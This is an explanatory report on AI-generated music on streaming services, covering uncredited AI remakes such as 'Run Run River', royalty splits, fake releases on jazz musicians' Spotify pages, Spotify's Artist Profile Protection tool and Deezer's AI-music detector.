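FAMM wants AI music labelled so that the public can decide whether to listen to it. A label would have informed Gooden, who stopped liking the song when she found out that it was made with AI. It would have been less useful to someone who thought they were hearing Smith, unless it also identified the voice.

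In March 2026, Sony Music said it had made more than 135,000 requests to remove imitations of its artists, Chow reported. A year earlier, it had put the number of deepfakes of its artists at more than 75,000. If Sony counted the same way both times, it found more than 160 a day in between. The count of requests does not show how many songs came down, how long they had been up or how many people had played them. It also leaves out imitations that Sony missed, and one released under an unfamiliar artist name is harder to search for than one falsely credited to Beyoncé.

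## "Run Run River" and AI remakes of existing songs

In late April 2026 a dance track called "Run Run River" began spreading on TikTok. Its words and tune came from "Angels Above Me," which the Californian reggae band Stick Figure released in 2019. The copying was obvious, unlike in the dispute over "I Run," and the argument was over who should collect the money.

Scott Woodruff, Stick Figure's founder and singer, wrote "Angels Above Me" with TJ O'Neill. A radio DJ in Pretoria played it on an online show during the pandemic, and the band became well known in South Africa. On 24 April a South African TikTok account that specialises in AI versions of popular songs posted a version of it with a female-sounding voice over a techno beat. Thomas Cussins, the band's manager, wrote in *AI Stole My Client's Song* (2026) that the lyrics, tune and structure were identical. The post did not mention the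 band or the writers, and its new title was taken from the song's first line.

### Charts, streams and credits

Other uploaders soon added their own versions, some called "Angel Above Me." According to The Atlantic's *AI Slop Is Coming for Your Playlists*, versions reached No. 1 on iTunes in Germany and Austria. Forbes' *Stick Figure Track Becomes Target Of Viral AI Infringement* (2026) adds Belgium, Denmark, Switzerland and Ireland, but places the hits on Apple Music's charts. If these were iTunes charts, they are weaker evidence of popularity, because iTunes ranks songs by paid downloads, which few people still buy.

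The song also reached No. 2 on the global chart of Shazam, an app that identifies music playing nearby. The chart reflects how often people look up a song, and when they looked up this one, the app showed them the name of the copy.

The Los Angeles Times' *Stick Figure fought AI bootleggers over its song. Is this streaming's future?* (2026) reported that Stick Figure's team estimated it had lost about 25 million royalty-earning streams. The team had an interest in a high figure, and it is debatable whether those streams were lost. Most people who found the song on TikTok that spring would probably never have played "Angels Above Me" otherwise, and The Atlantic noted that the original's streams also rose.

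Forbes described the writers, Woodruff and O'Neill, as uncredited and unpaid. The Atlantic said only that the copies did not always credit them, so a few versions may have earned them some money.

The band's managers first had to persuade distributors and streaming services that the copies were fraud rather than covers or remixes. More than a hundred versions were in circulation. The team considered leaving one up, with proper credit and perhaps 20% for the uploader, which Woodruff called "making a deal with the devil." Talks with the TikTok account MDBHouse failed, and the band decided it wanted no AI versions on streaming services. It then released its own dance remix with the DJs David Guetta and Alok, called "Run Run River (Angels Above Me)." It is not known how many copies the services removed or whether the band recovered any royalties.

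Spotify's refusal to pay for bot streams would not have helped, since the people playing "Run Run River" seem to have been real.

### Who is paid for a cover

If the copies count as covers, Woodruff and O'Neill are owed only the smaller composition share. At $0.004 a stream, the industry average that Kapwing's *The Most Streamed and Top-Earning AI Music Artists* uses, 25 million streams earn $100,000. Spotify's split of roughly four to one gives $80,000 of that to the recording and $20,000 to the composition. Where the money goes depends on what the uploader delivered:

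| What the uploader delivered | Uploader's side | Stick Figure's side |
|---|---|---|
| A new recording of the song, with the writers named | $80,000 | $20,000 |
| A new recording, with the uploader named as writer | $100,000 | Nothing, until someone corrects it |
| An altered copy of the band's own recording, properly claimed | Nothing | $100,000 |

These estimates are rough because the plays were spread over several services that pay different rates, and if the $0.004 covers only the recording, the composition would earn about $25,000 more. But the estimates fit what Cussins said in the first days, that the copies were earning tens of thousands of dollars.

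Woodruff and O'Neill get their $20,000 only if somebody connects the new recording with their song. In the United States, the Mechanical Licensing Collective does this for streaming by matching recordings to registered compositions. A track is hard to match if it has a new title and names no writers. The maker of the King Lizard Wizard tracks did name Stu Mackenzie. The collective holds money that it cannot match, and after about three years the law lets it divide unclaimed money among publishers by market share. The writers of a disguised cover could therefore lose their royalties to other songwriters.

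### When a cover licence is enough

Under US copyright law, once a songwriter has allowed the release of a recording, anyone may record and distribute a new version without asking if they pay a set royalty. The streaming services already hold licences for this, so a person uploading a straight cover mainly has to name the song and its writers correctly. The performer may rearrange the song to suit a new style but may not change its basic melody or fundamental character.

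Changing the words or building a new song around an old tune requires permission from the writers, who can set their price. The Atlantic cites Ariana Grande, who gave up 90% of the songwriting royalties on "7 Rings" for using a tune from *The Sound of Music*. On the same terms, Woodruff and O'Neill would have received $18,000 of the $20,000 in the example.

A cover licence also does not permit reuse of the original recording, which needs its owner's permission. The dispute over "Run Run River" was mostly about this. Cussins told The Times that an unauthorised AI clone "can inherently not be a cover", but a newly generated recording of the same words and tune might well qualify as one. His stronger argument is that the makers took the band's recording and "tweaked the waveforms" to get past the AI companies' filters. If so, the track resembles the sped-up Lady Gaga song in Universal's complaint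 against Believe, and the band's side is owed the recording money as well.

The reports mostly support him. The Times described the track as the 2019 single, sped up, with an altered lead vocal and a dance-music kick drum. Songfacts' *Angels Above Me* likewise says somebody put Woodruff's recorded voice through an AI remix tool, which could also have made it sound female. Nobody has published a technical comparison, though, and there are over a hundred versions, so the answer may differ between them.

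Suno told The Atlantic that it filters out unauthorised uses of artists' existing songs, but did not know whether anyone had made these remixes with its tools. The Atlantic's writer easily generated an Elliott Smith song with the exact original lyrics, so such filters evidently don't catch everything.

### Songs their makers had not finished

The cover licence also does not apply to unreleased songs, such as Benedict Cork's "Something Kinda Strange," which a stranger completed from a TikTok clip. The clip probably does not count as a release in the legal sense, so the stranger would have needed Cork's permission even for a faithful, correctly credited version.

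Cork heard about the release from people who messaged him. Chow reports that Cork found it funny at first, then was impressed by the technology, and then became "a little more angry." One of the lines he wished he had written was "Something kinda dangerous in the way you say my name." If a version with that line had become a hit, it would have been unclear who could claim to have written it. Cork had not, and if a generator did, the line may have no human author.

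The rock band Torus, from Milton Keynes in England, was in a weaker position. It was working on a grunge version of Billie Eilish's "Ocean Eyes" after a short clip of it did well on TikTok. Before the band released the full recording, a complete version appeared on Spotify. The band believes somebody used AI to finish its cover, according to eWeek's *Indie Band Claims AI Hijacked Their Billie Eilish Cover Before Release* (2025). Torus did not write "Ocean Eyes," so it would get no composition share even if the credits were accurate. If the uploader generated a new recording and didn't reuse the clip's audio, the result might be a lawful cover. Torus still lost the chance to release its own arrangement first.

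### Cover acts in playlists

The uploaders of "Run Run River" needed TikTok to make the song popular, but other operations put their covers where people are already listening. Around the time of the metalcore fakes in 2024, users of a Reddit forum for country music noticed bands with names like Highway Outlaws, Waterfront Wranglers and Saltwater Saddles. According to Houghton's *Spotify is swamped with AI cover bands farming millions of streams*, the bands had hundreds of thousands of monthly listeners, no real social media presence, biographies that read like AI writing, and no original songs.

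The bands did not need fans because their covers were in playlists beside dozens of songs by real artists. Futurism summarised the finding of Slate's investigation as a scheme to place AI covers in otherwise legitimate playlists and collect millions of listens. Someone who starts a playlist of classic country hits and puts the phone away will hear the covers too, and a familiar song in a plausible voice will often play past the 30-second mark.

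Houghton pointed out that this may be legal if the operators pay the songwriters, or if the service identifies and pays them. The original singers lose out because a cover takes a playlist spot that their recording could have had. A reader later commented that Spotify seemed to have removed the bands' releases.

### What AI acts earn, and how anyone knows

Spotify does not publish earnings by track or say which tracks are AI-generated, so every estimate of AI acts' earnings relies on guesses about which acts to count and how much a stream pays.

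Kapwing, a video-editing company, took its acts from a website that charts AI music and estimated their Spotify earnings by multiplying their lifetime streams by $0.004. It estimated that the blues singer Enlly Blue had earned about $380,000 from nearly 100 million streams, and that 14 other acts had six-figure totals. Bandwagon's *AI artists have earned an estimated US$6.1 million on Spotify & YouTube* reports that Kapwing used a YouTube rate of $2.12 per thousand views, the midpoint of a default range on the statistics site SocialBlade. At that rate, one creator's 941 million views would have earned nearly $2 million, but advertising rates vary so much by country and kind of video that the real sum could be very different.

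Two volunteer sites use AI detectors to pick the acts they track. Bandwagon reported in *This site exposes how AI artists are cashing in on Spotify* that SlopTracker's first 50 acts had earned an estimated $2.7 million from just their top songs and were earning about $312,000 more each month. SoullessMusic estimated that the acts in its database earn $5.7 million a year, including $1.5 million for the most popular, mikeeysmind. SoullessMusic's founder, Graeme Fulton, reviews each submission by hand, but he told 404 Media in *Spotify's AI Problem Is So Bad Random People Are Stepping In* that false positives will happen.

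Wu, Passananti and colleagues (2026) at the University of Chicago used the most careful method, in *An Empirical Analysis of AI Slop in Music Streaming*. They identified AI tracks on Spotify by looking up the same recordings on Deezer, which labels AI music. Multiplying Spotify's total payouts by AI music's share of all plays, as the pro-rata formula does, they estimated that AI tracks earned about 0.3% of royalties, or $13.4 million, from January to May 2026. About 93% of AI tracks did not reach the 1,000 plays needed for payment, and three-quarters of those that did earned less than $10 in the five months. Only 1,632 tracks earned more than $1,000. The calculation treats every play as equal, though plays in rich countries pay more, and it cannot separate bot plays from real ones.

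These estimates mix covers with new songs, so none of them shows what remakes alone earn. They do suggest that remakes rarely catch on, and that a person who uploads thousands is betting that a few will. Wu and colleagues calculated that a year's subscriptions to Suno and a distributor would cost only about $126 and cover 6,000 tracks, or about two cents each.

In February 2026 several artists' rights groups published an open letter, "Say No To Suno," saying that AI music dilutes the royalty pools of real artists, Michigan Public reported. If AI music takes 0.3% of the pool, a musician who earns $1,000 from Spotify loses about $3 to it. Stick Figure's possible loss of $100,000, by contrast, falls on one band.

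### Are these accidental streams?

Many plays of "Run Run River" were not accidental streams. People who heard the track in a TikTok video and looked it up got the recording they wanted, and those who had never heard of Stick Figure could not have mistaken it for the band's work. South Africans who already knew the 2019 song are more likely to have been misled, for instance by searching for "Angels Above Me" and playing "Angel Above Me." The number who did so is unknown.

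The country playlists are harder to judge. Some listeners knowingly enjoy a cover, while others mistake the singer for the star who made the song famous, which makes their plays accidental. But there must also be many who never think about who is singing, especially while driving or working. They did not choose Highway Outlaws or believe they were hearing anybody else, so the definition of an accidental stream does not really fit them, although they may be the largest group. Listening closely may not help. A writer in The Spectator admitted to being unable to spot the AI-generated tracks on their own playlist.

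Woodruff found that some listeners were glad to learn the truth. Stick Figure's fans commented under the copies, telling people to credit the band, and others replied that they had just listened to the original too.

### Covers have always existed

Stick Figure has recorded covers itself, including Green Day's "Boulevard of Broken Dreams" in 2023. US law lets people record covers without asking permission, and a successful cover earns the songwriter money and can revive interest in the original recording. Playlist filler also predates AI. The Reddit user who exposed the country bands, calibuildr, said the practice had apparently gone on for years, and that the change was that anyone could now make a track with vocals.

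"We used to spend weeks making a cover song," Woodruff told The Times in reply, whereas AI can make ten versions in minutes, so someone could upload versions all day and hope that one takes off. A songwriter would be better off with ten credited covers than with one, but this speed hurts the people who have to get uncredited covers removed. Takedown notices work on one track at a time, as The Atlantic noted, and a new version costs the uploader almost nothing.

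The missing credit is the better objection. A cover called "Angels Above Me" that names Woodruff and O'Neill as writers pays them and leads curious listeners to Stick Figure. "Run Run River" did neither until fans intervened. The country covers also differ from it in keeping the songs' titles, apparently so that listeners would recognize them.

Adam Gross, who works with Cussins at the band's management company, argued that if software can recreate a song at the press of a button, it should be able to credit the people who wrote it. Cussins wants distributors to identify the source of AI-generated music and pass most of the income to the original creators, with all the composition money going to the writers. But when Wu and colleagues submitted eight AI-generated songs to each of 11 distributors, only two recognised any of them as AI, and nine approved all eight. TuneCore approved all eight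 despite its policy against AI music. Its owner, Believe, has promised since spring 2026 to try to block songs made with Suno.

Cussins also wants user-centric payment, which he says would raise payouts to artists with devoted fans by about half. It would not solve this problem, because a subscriber who played nothing but "Run Run River" all month would send their whole contribution to the uploader.

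### The licensed version

Spotify is building a paid tool for making some of these remakes legally. On 21 May 2026 it announced a deal with Universal Music Group that will let fans make AI covers and remixes of songs by participating artists and songwriters. The music publisher Kobalt joined in August, according to *Spotify has roped the indie publisher Kobalt into its AI platform* (Bonk, 2026). *Believe, TuneCore Artists Can Opt Into Spotify's AI Remix Tool* (Hypebot, 2026) reported that Believe and TuneCore signed an agreement in October that lets their artists opt in and earn royalties. Six months earlier, Universal was still suing both companies over altered copies of its recordings.

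Subscribers will pay extra for Spotify's AI cover and remix tool. Spotify has not announced a price or a date, but the Financial Times reported that it was considering $4 to $5 a month and that talks with Sony and Warner were continuing, according to EconoTimes' *Spotify Weighs a $4-to-$5 Monthly Fee for AI Remix Tool, FT Reports* (2026). Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026) reported that Spotify plans to launch the tool in early 2027 and may unveil it around the Grammy Awards in February.

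The tool might suit a fan who wants to hear a favourite song as a dance track. It offers less to someone like the owner of MDBHouse, who can already make a remix cheaply elsewhere and collect royalties on it. The tool also depends on consent, and Gross complained to The Times that independent labels, managers and artists had no part in the large companies' negotiations over AI music. The TuneCore agreement partly addresses that complaint. But Stick Figure has said it wants no AI versions of its song on streaming services, so a fan who wants one would still have to use an unlicensed generator.

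## Jazz musicians' pages, Spotify's approval tool and a reporter's test

In early 2026, one jazz musician after another had their name put on music unconnected with any of their songs, a problem that a licensed remix tool does not solve. According to The Honest Broker's *Is Spotify Enabling Massive Impersonation of Famous Jazz Musicians?*, a listener named Biff LaTourette wrote to the newsletter on 28 February about an EP that Spotify had offered him that morning. It was presented as a collaboration between the pianist Benny Green and the singer Freddy Cole, who died in 2020. Green confirmed that he had not released it and said his manager was trying to get it taken down. He also asked his fans whether anyone knew how to make Spotify act. A week later the EP was still streaming, and there were copies on Tidal and SoundCloud.

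Then the Atlanta drummer Justin Chesarek found another fake. He had just finished working on Nat Adderley's "Hippodelphia" with a student when Spotify recommended a new track by Adderley, a trumpeter who died in 2000. The track had no trumpet. Adderley was Black, but the artwork showed a white trumpeter, along with a musician who had three hands. The credits named Adderley as the artist and somebody else as the lyricist.

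Twelve minutes after Chesarek's message, LaTourette wrote again to say that nine of the 65 tracks in that morning's Release Radar were fakes. They carried the names of the singers Abbey Lincoln and Jazzmeia Horn, the bassist Marc Johnson and the composer Billy Strayhorn, among others. Most of the releases had a single track, but the one under Johnson's name had five, which LaTourette thought were better made than the rest.

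LaTourette evidently plays a lot of jazz, so his playlist is weak evidence of what other listeners get. But it shows how well Release Radar suits this kind of fake. Release Radar includes at most one song per artist each week, and in most weeks a fake credited to a composer who died in 1967 has no real release to compete with.

The Honest Broker suggested that the uploaders had started with jazz because its musicians have complicated discographies and few listeners know enough to spot a fake. The point about discographies is more convincing. Anyone looking for Nat Adderley will notice that a track has no trumpet, but an extra title in a very long list of albums may go unnoticed for months. Record companies also still release old concert tapes by dead jazz musicians, so a 2026 date beside Adderley's name is not suspicious in itself.

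### Jason Moran and *For You*

Some living jazz musicians don't watch their pages either. Jason Moran, a pianist and composer who used to be artistic director for jazz at the Kennedy Center in Washington, uploads his music only to Bandcamp, a site where musicians sell directly to listeners. He still has a Spotify page because his former label, Blue Note, owns his early recordings and keeps them there.

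In March the bassist Burniss Earl Travis called Moran about a new record he had seen on that page, which he did not believe was Moran's. The Guardian's *‘It has your name on it, but I don’t think it’s you’* (2026) reports that Moran found an EP called *For You*, with an anime-style cover of a young woman sitting in the rain. The music was indie pop, and Moran said there was "not even a piano player on this whole damn record."

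Moran complained to Spotify, first to a chatbot and then to a person, who confirmed his identity and filed a claim for him. The EP was off his page 72 hours later, while Emily Portman waited three weeks. Within days, an album by a real Belgian avant-garde band called Schntzl appeared on Moran's page. Spotify said a metadata mix-up can cause this, which is believable here because Schntzl had nothing to gain from Moran's listeners.

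*For You* later appeared on YouTube with the same cover and track list, but not on Moran's artist profile there, and it had about 20 plays. Nobody has published its Spotify count, so the two cannot be properly compared, but the low YouTube figure suggests that the music attracted almost no listeners when it was not on his profile.

Moran posted a video about the episode, and other musicians wrote to him that the same thing had happened to them, in some cases for years. He said they included the saxophonist Antonio Hart, the drummer Nate Smith and the singer Dee Dee Bridgewater. He thought it was unfair to artists that Spotify leaves a fake up until they find it.

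### Spotify's rules before the approval tool

The rules that Spotify announced in September 2025, six months before Moran's call, covered voice clones, spam and music on the wrong page, but they mostly failed to catch the jazz fakes. An indie-pop EP on a pianist's page does not clone the pianist's voice, and a single track under Abbey Lincoln's name does not look like a mass upload, although whoever made it may have uploaded dozens under other names. Both were on the wrong page, but Spotify still relied largely on somebody noticing that.

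A case soon after the announcement had shown the same weakness. A single falsely credited to Volcano Choir, a side project of Bon Iver's Justin Vernon, appeared on the band's pages on Spotify, Tidal and Deezer, but not on Apple Music. Spotify removed it after a reporter asked about it, according to Futurism's *Not for Emma*.

By October 2025, Spotify also had a tool that let artists report a wrong release before it went live, a spokesman told the US public radio network NPR. This was an improvement for artists like Paul Bender of The Sweet Enoughs, who had seen fake singles coming but couldn't stop them. But Spotify still made the decision, and artists had to make a case for each release.

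### How Artist Profile Protection works

In late March 2026 Spotify began testing Artist Profile Protection, a tool that let artists vet releases themselves. The company called artist identity "a top priority for 2026" and said that easily made AI tracks had worsened the problem of wrongly credited music, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Amid rise of AI deepfakes, Spotify to let artists vet releases*.

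Somebody on the artist's team first turns on the tool in Spotify for Artists, the account system where musicians manage their pages. When a distributor then delivers a release that names the artist, Spotify notifies the team and adds the release to a list for review. The team can check which company delivered it. If they approve the release, it appears on the artist's page, counts in the artist's statistics and can be recommended to the artist's listeners. If they decline it, Spotify does not list the artist on it.

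In the first version of the tool, a release would appear on an artist's page only if the artist approved it. Paine's *Amid concerns about AI fakes, Spotify trials Artist Profile Protection feature* quotes a Spotify post promising this, and an early copy of Spotify's help page confirms that a release would not list an artist who took no action. This was the strongest form of the protection, and it would have kept a fake off the page of an artist who was on tour, ill or not reading email.

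Checking every release by hand would be tiresome for a musician who puts out a lot of music, so Spotify added an artist key, a secret code that the artist gives to a distributor they trust. DistroKid, for example, lets its customers enter the code when they upload. A release that arrives with the right key counts as approved and comes out on schedule.

An uploader can pick Moran's page from a distributor's list without proving who they are. Using the key at least shows that the artist gave a code to someone on the uploader's side. If the key leaks, the artist has to ask Spotify for a new one, and releases already sent with the old key may then need manual approval.

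The tool covers featured artists and remixers as well as main artists. A featured singer who does not approve a track does not appear in the credits, but the track can still come out. A main artist who has chosen to block unapproved releases holds up the whole track for everyone named on it by not approving it.

Spotify changed the default during the test. A later copy of Spotify's help page, still written for the limited trial, lists Review as the standard setting. Under Review, releases go live as scheduled unless the artist removes themselves, either beforehand or within 28 days afterwards. The stricter arrangement, now called Block, had become an advanced setting that only some testers could use, and artist keys worked only with it. Spotify also warned that releases from some providers might not be eligible for removal or approval.

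### Artists without accounts and artists who have died

An artist's estate or whoever holds the rights can use the tool on the artist's behalf, but only with a Spotify for Artists account. Spotify's own detection and its existing complaint systems had let *For You* through, but a spokesperson told The Guardian that the company would keep relying on them for everyone else, alive or dead.

Moran asked how John Coltrane or Billie Holiday was supposed to object to a "just-found" concert from Paris in 1952. Holiday's estate could object if it had an account and somebody checked it. Many less famous musicians have no active estate, or have heirs who have never heard of Spotify for Artists. Moran could presumably get an account, since Spotify had already confirmed who he was, but he would then be monitoring a service he had chosen not to use.

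Spotify's early guidance recommended the tool to artists who had common names, had repeatedly had releases wrongly added to their pages, or were not actively releasing music. Artists who are not releasing music need the tool most but are the least likely to log in and find it.

### Sonny Criss's new singles

The saxophonist Sonny Criss died in 1977. Five months after Spotify began its test, his page had two new singles, "Tell me why" and "but a heartache," Wilkins (2026) reported on 31 August in *Spotify and YouTube Profiles of Legendary Jazz Musicians Hijacked*. Both had an anime girl on the cover and credited a composer called Zainul Irpan. Similar releases had appeared on the pages of the singer Jean Carne, the cornetist Red Nichols and the clarinettist Jimmie Noone. All the releases carried a copyright notice for "Ami bacuk," which suggests a single source.

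These fakes were better than the spring's. The two tracks attributed to Criss really were jazz, with an alto saxophone and a rhythm section. Music identification software didn't recognise them, so they were apparently not old recordings with new titles. Wilkins thought they would have been hard to tell from Criss's own work without the cover art. Someone playing a playlist of old bebop with the phone in another room wouldn't see the cover art and would probably hear both tracks through. Each play past 30 seconds could earn money.

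The same tracks were on Amazon Music and YouTube. On YouTube, one of the anime girls had replaced Criss's picture. Spotify's tool does not cover either service. YouTube's *Manage releases and update your discography* describes how an artist with an official channel can select "This is not my release" and ask for its removal. Criss cannot do this, and other artists can do it only after the release appears.

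Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) had described the AI Persona badge earlier that month. The badge would not have warned anyone either, because Criss was a real person.

### The test on Lathe of Heaven

Most accounts of how fakes reach artists' pages rely on inference because the uploaders stay hidden. In September 2026, the reporter Emanuel Maiberg, who had earlier investigated the fake Blaze Foley song, uploaded fake music himself.

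In *I Hijacked a Real Artist's Spotify with AI Music*, Maiberg (2026) describes making a song called "Riding High" by giving a simple prompt to the music generator Udio, then releasing it under the name of Lathe of Heaven, a punk band from Brooklyn. On 10 September it appeared, without the band's knowledge, on its verified Spotify page and on its pages on Apple Music, Tidal and Amazon Music. Maiberg did not try to imitate the band. The song sounded nothing like the band's earlier work, the voice was not its singer Gage Allison's, and the cover did not match its usual style or logo.

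The weakness was the honor system Lopatto had described two years earlier, when fake albums appeared on the pages of HEALTH and Standards. Maiberg wrote that the loophole had existed for years.

Another writer had nearly run the same experiment. In Hearing Things' *Why Is It So Easy to Flood Streaming With AI Slop?*, the writer prepared an 11-minute spoken-word piece under the name of the rock band Wild Pink and stopped just before submitting it. The last barrier was a declaration that the uploader was not using another artist's name without approval, which would not stop an impostor willing to lie.

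Maiberg's test showed that an outsider with no connection to a band, no stolen password and no special skill could put an AI-generated song on the band's official pages. All four services accepted the song. Some fakes may still come from insiders, hacked accounts or two bands with the same name, but a fake doesn't require any of these.

One song on one small band's pages cannot show how often the method works. Maiberg might have been lucky, or a distributor might have stopped the next attempt. The services may also watch major stars more closely. Begeek's *Spotify piégé par de faux morceaux IA sur de vraies pages d’artistes* (2026) reports that a group called Odette Child had been tracking such fakes since July and had found more than 300 AI-generated songs under the names of celebrities, dead jazz musicians and others, including Taylor Swift. That makes luck an unlikely explanation for Maiberg's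 result. But the tally doesn't give a success rate either, because it includes only fakes that got through and were noticed.

The test also wasn't designed to measure money. A tune that any fan would reject at once might have struggled to reach the 1,000 plays Spotify requires before it pays royalties, while Criss's imitator, with the saxophone listeners would expect, might have passed that number easily.

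The test also harmed Lathe of Heaven, which had not volunteered. Fans who opened the band's page on 10 September found a fake single, just as they would have with any other impostor. The test would have worked nearly as well with a band that had agreed beforehand, as long as the distributor and the streaming services didn't know. Lathe of Heaven's singer told 404 Media that making and releasing music by hand was among the last real reasons to carry on, and that seeing embarrassing songs appear under the band's name was deeply discouraging.

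### What the companies said

Spotify acknowledged that pages nobody actively manages are particularly vulnerable. It pointed to the approval tool, which was still in a limited test almost six months after its announcement. It also said it was investing heavily in detection and working with distributors to stop wrong deliveries at the source, and mentioned its spam filter and new verification badge.

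Spotify's verification badge would not have helped. Spotify says "Verified by Spotify" means that it has reviewed a profile and that the profile meets its criteria for authenticity and trust. Lathe of Heaven's page was verified, and "Riding High" appeared on it. The badge indicates that the page belongs to a real band, but a fan could easily think it means the band made everything on the page, which would make a fake more convincing.

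Amazon Music said it was improving its detection and its work with partners and rightsholders. A year earlier, a Tidal spokesperson had told NPR that all platforms faced an influx of AI tracks from outside distributors and that Tidal was looking for better ways to identify, tag and sometimes remove them. Maiberg concluded that neither the streaming services nor the distributors were taking responsibility.

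Distributors were under pressure over AI music that autumn, but some of their effort went into detecting whether songs were machine-made. In October, Gouveia (2026) complained in *The AI Purge Has Begun*, a post on his music-business newsletter, that a crackdown on AI songs at distributors such as DistroKid was deleting real musicians' work because the software could not tell who was human. He was angry on behalf of a friend who had been affected, and he described the harm more than he measured it. Checking whether uploaders have the right to use an artist's name would at least avoid that error, because the check is the same whether a song was made with Udio or by human musicians.

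### The November extension

Spotify said on 20 October that it would widen its artist controls by the end of the year, EconoTimes reported, and on 17 November it opened Artist Profile Protection, a free tool, to every artist. By then, Sony Music had asked platforms to remove more than 260,000 deepfake songs, nearly double its March figure, according to an October Billboard report cited in Technopolis News' *Spotify abre a todos os artistas sua ferramenta contra deepfakes* (2026). If Sony counted both totals the same way, it had gone from finding about 160 imitations a day to roughly 600.

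The tool that Spotify opened to everyone is the milder one from the later part of the test, with stricter treatment as an advanced setting. This is how a fake single fares under each setting:

| | Tool off | Review, the default | Block, the advanced setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Nobody asks the artist | Spotify notifies the artist, who can remove themselves | Spotify waits for the artist's approval |
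| If the artist does nothing | It appears on the page | It appears on the page | It stays off the page |
| After release | The artist complains and waits | The artist can remove themselves, for 28 days under the trial's rules | Usually nothing to remove |
| The artist's real releases | On schedule | On schedule | On schedule with a key or prompt approval |

If Lathe of Heaven had been using Review in September, it would have received a notice about "Riding High" and could have removed its name before release day. Under Block, the single would have stayed off its page even if the band had ignored the notice. With the tool off, the same test would probably give the same result today. The extension therefore protects artists on Spotify only if they use it, and fully only if they find the advanced setting.

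Houghton wrote that removal applies to "eligible" releases, the same word Spotify used when it excluded some providers during the trial. It is unclear how many providers are still excluded. Removing a name from a release also does not necessarily delete the release, so the song may stay on the service under somebody else's name, as Bender's fakes did. Spotify's instructions send artists who want further action to separate forms for mixed-up or illegal music. Royalties presumably still go to the same recipient, since they depend on who delivered the song, not whose name is on it.

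The 28 days may also be too long for the artist's fans. Release Radar can include a new song for up to four weeks, so a musician who checks once a month could remove a fake after Spotify had finished recommending it.

The tool works best on honest mistakes. Moran could have removed the Schntzl album quickly, and Schntzl would have been glad to have its record on the right page. Hans (2026), in *Zo bescherm je je Spotify-profiel tegen AI-fakes*, describes a harder case from the Netherlands. Moke, a band that broke up some time ago, still has a profile, and new releases by AI acts keep appearing on it. A former member with the right login could stop this, but until someone does, Moke is no better protected than it was before November.

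Spotify says it is the only streaming service to give artists this much control, so the band's pages on Apple Music, Tidal and Amazon Music are as open as they were. White (2026), in *Spotify Gives Artists More Control Over AI Impersonation*, reported in late November that Tidal was moving to ban fully AI-generated music and asked why Spotify would not follow. A ban would cover "Riding High" if Tidal recognised it as AI, but not stolen demos under Beyoncé's name or a human keyboard player's cheap instrumental on Standards' page. Spotify's tool would catch all of these because it lets artists approve releases under their names, however the music was made.

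### Should approval be the default?

Spotify could have kept its first version, which put nothing on a protected page without approval, and turned it on for everyone. The argument for doing so is that people seldom change default settings, and that the musicians who most need protection never open the settings. The artists Houghton named as testers, such as the DJ Diplo and the singer Samia, have managers or labels to deal with a notice. Small artists, as Begeek noted, do not always have a team to watch every release.

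But the tool could also hurt a small band by delaying its genuine release. Approvals could take up to 24 hours to process during the trial, and a release without one might not come out on time. A missed release date matters to a band that has booked a show and spent its savings on promotion for that Friday. Each featured singer and remixer also has to answer a message, and a main artist who forgets to answer delays them all. Houghton thought the tool was a practical fix because it left release schedules alone by default.

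Most independent musicians can avoid the delay. Someone who releases everything through one distributor would give it a key once and have little else to do. A musician who released a single every month without a key would have to approve twelve releases a year, which is a nuisance but takes far less time than Bender spent dealing with the fakes. The burden is greater for people who work with many collaborators or whose distributor can't handle keys.

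The default would be much harder to apply to pages that nobody manages. Blue Note may want to add an old Moran session to the page where it already keeps his albums. If approval were compulsory and only Moran could give it, he could hold up his former label's lawful release by ignoring Spotify, as he already does. The label would need its own key or another way to prove its right to the recording. Adam Berkowitz, who studies AI and copyright in music at the University of Alabama, raised a related objection to automatic removals, telling The Guardian that courts, not private companies, should enforce the law. But holding a release for a day or two is milder than deleting it, and Spotify already decides what goes on its pages.

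A narrower default seems better than either extreme. Spotify could hold releases only for pages whose artist has died or has released nothing for years, and ask the label or estate that supplied the existing catalogue to approve them. Delaying a new Sonny Criss single by two days would harm few people. For active artists, Spotify could hold a release when it comes from a company that has never delivered their music. That check would have caught the fake on the Standards page in 2024, but it is weaker for small acts, because a popular distributor has many clients and an impostor may use the same one as the band. Of these measures, only the key would distinguish the band from the impostor in that case.

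## Deezer's removal of AI tracks from recommendations

Deezer, the French streaming service, identifies AI music by analysing the sound of each track, whereas Spotify's approval tool relies on artists to say which releases are theirs. Since January 2025 Deezer has run detection software on its music, and it keeps anything the software judges to be wholly AI-generated out of editorial playlists and automatic recommendations. Listeners can still search for and play these tracks, which Deezer has tagged as AI-generated since June 2025. Because Deezer publishes figures on both uploads and listening, it is the nearest thing to a test of what happens when a service stops recommending AI music.

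### How the detector works

A music generator first produces a compressed description of a song, which a decoder then expands into sound. The usual way of turning a few audio samples into many leaves faint peaks of energy at regularly spaced frequencies. For example, a step that raises the sampling rate from 1,000 to 8,000 samples a second leaves peaks at 0, 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 hertz. Real decoders use several such steps in a row, so their patterns are more complex.

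Dugelay, Barand and colleagues explain in *Improved robustness in AI-generated music detection* (2026) that the peaks' positions depend only on how the decoder is built, not on the music it was trained on. People usually can't hear the peaks, and recorded music rarely contains them.

In 2025, Deezer's researchers published a detector that averages the energy at each frequency over the whole track, subtracts the smooth curve underneath, and checks the peaks that remain between 5,000 and 16,000 hertz. Each generator has its own pattern of peaks, so this kind of software can also distinguish Suno tracks from Udio tracks.

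Deezer says the AI detector it uses is 99.8% accurate. According to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), it misses about two in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human ones. With 90,000 AI tracks arriving each day, it would miss about 180. If as many human tracks arrived, it would wrongly flag at most nine a day, or about 3,300 a year. Deezer applies the AI tag to whole albums to reduce errors further.

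### Altered audio, new generators and part-human songs

Changing a track's speed moves the peaks because it raises or lowers every frequency. Dugelay and colleagues, from the École Centrale de Lyon and Deezer's research team, tested the 2025 detector on songs from version 5 of Suno, played at 0.7 to 1.4 times normal speed. It caught nearly all the unaltered songs. Judging by its scores, it caught only about 0.4% of the altered ones, and about 60% after training on altered examples.

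Their own detector arranges frequencies on a logarithmic scale, where a change of speed shifts the whole pattern without changing its shape. The software tries the pattern at every position and keeps the best match. After the same training, it caught about 98% of the altered songs. It caught only about 16% of songs whose pitch was changed but whose length was not, although a different threshold might have recovered many of the rest.

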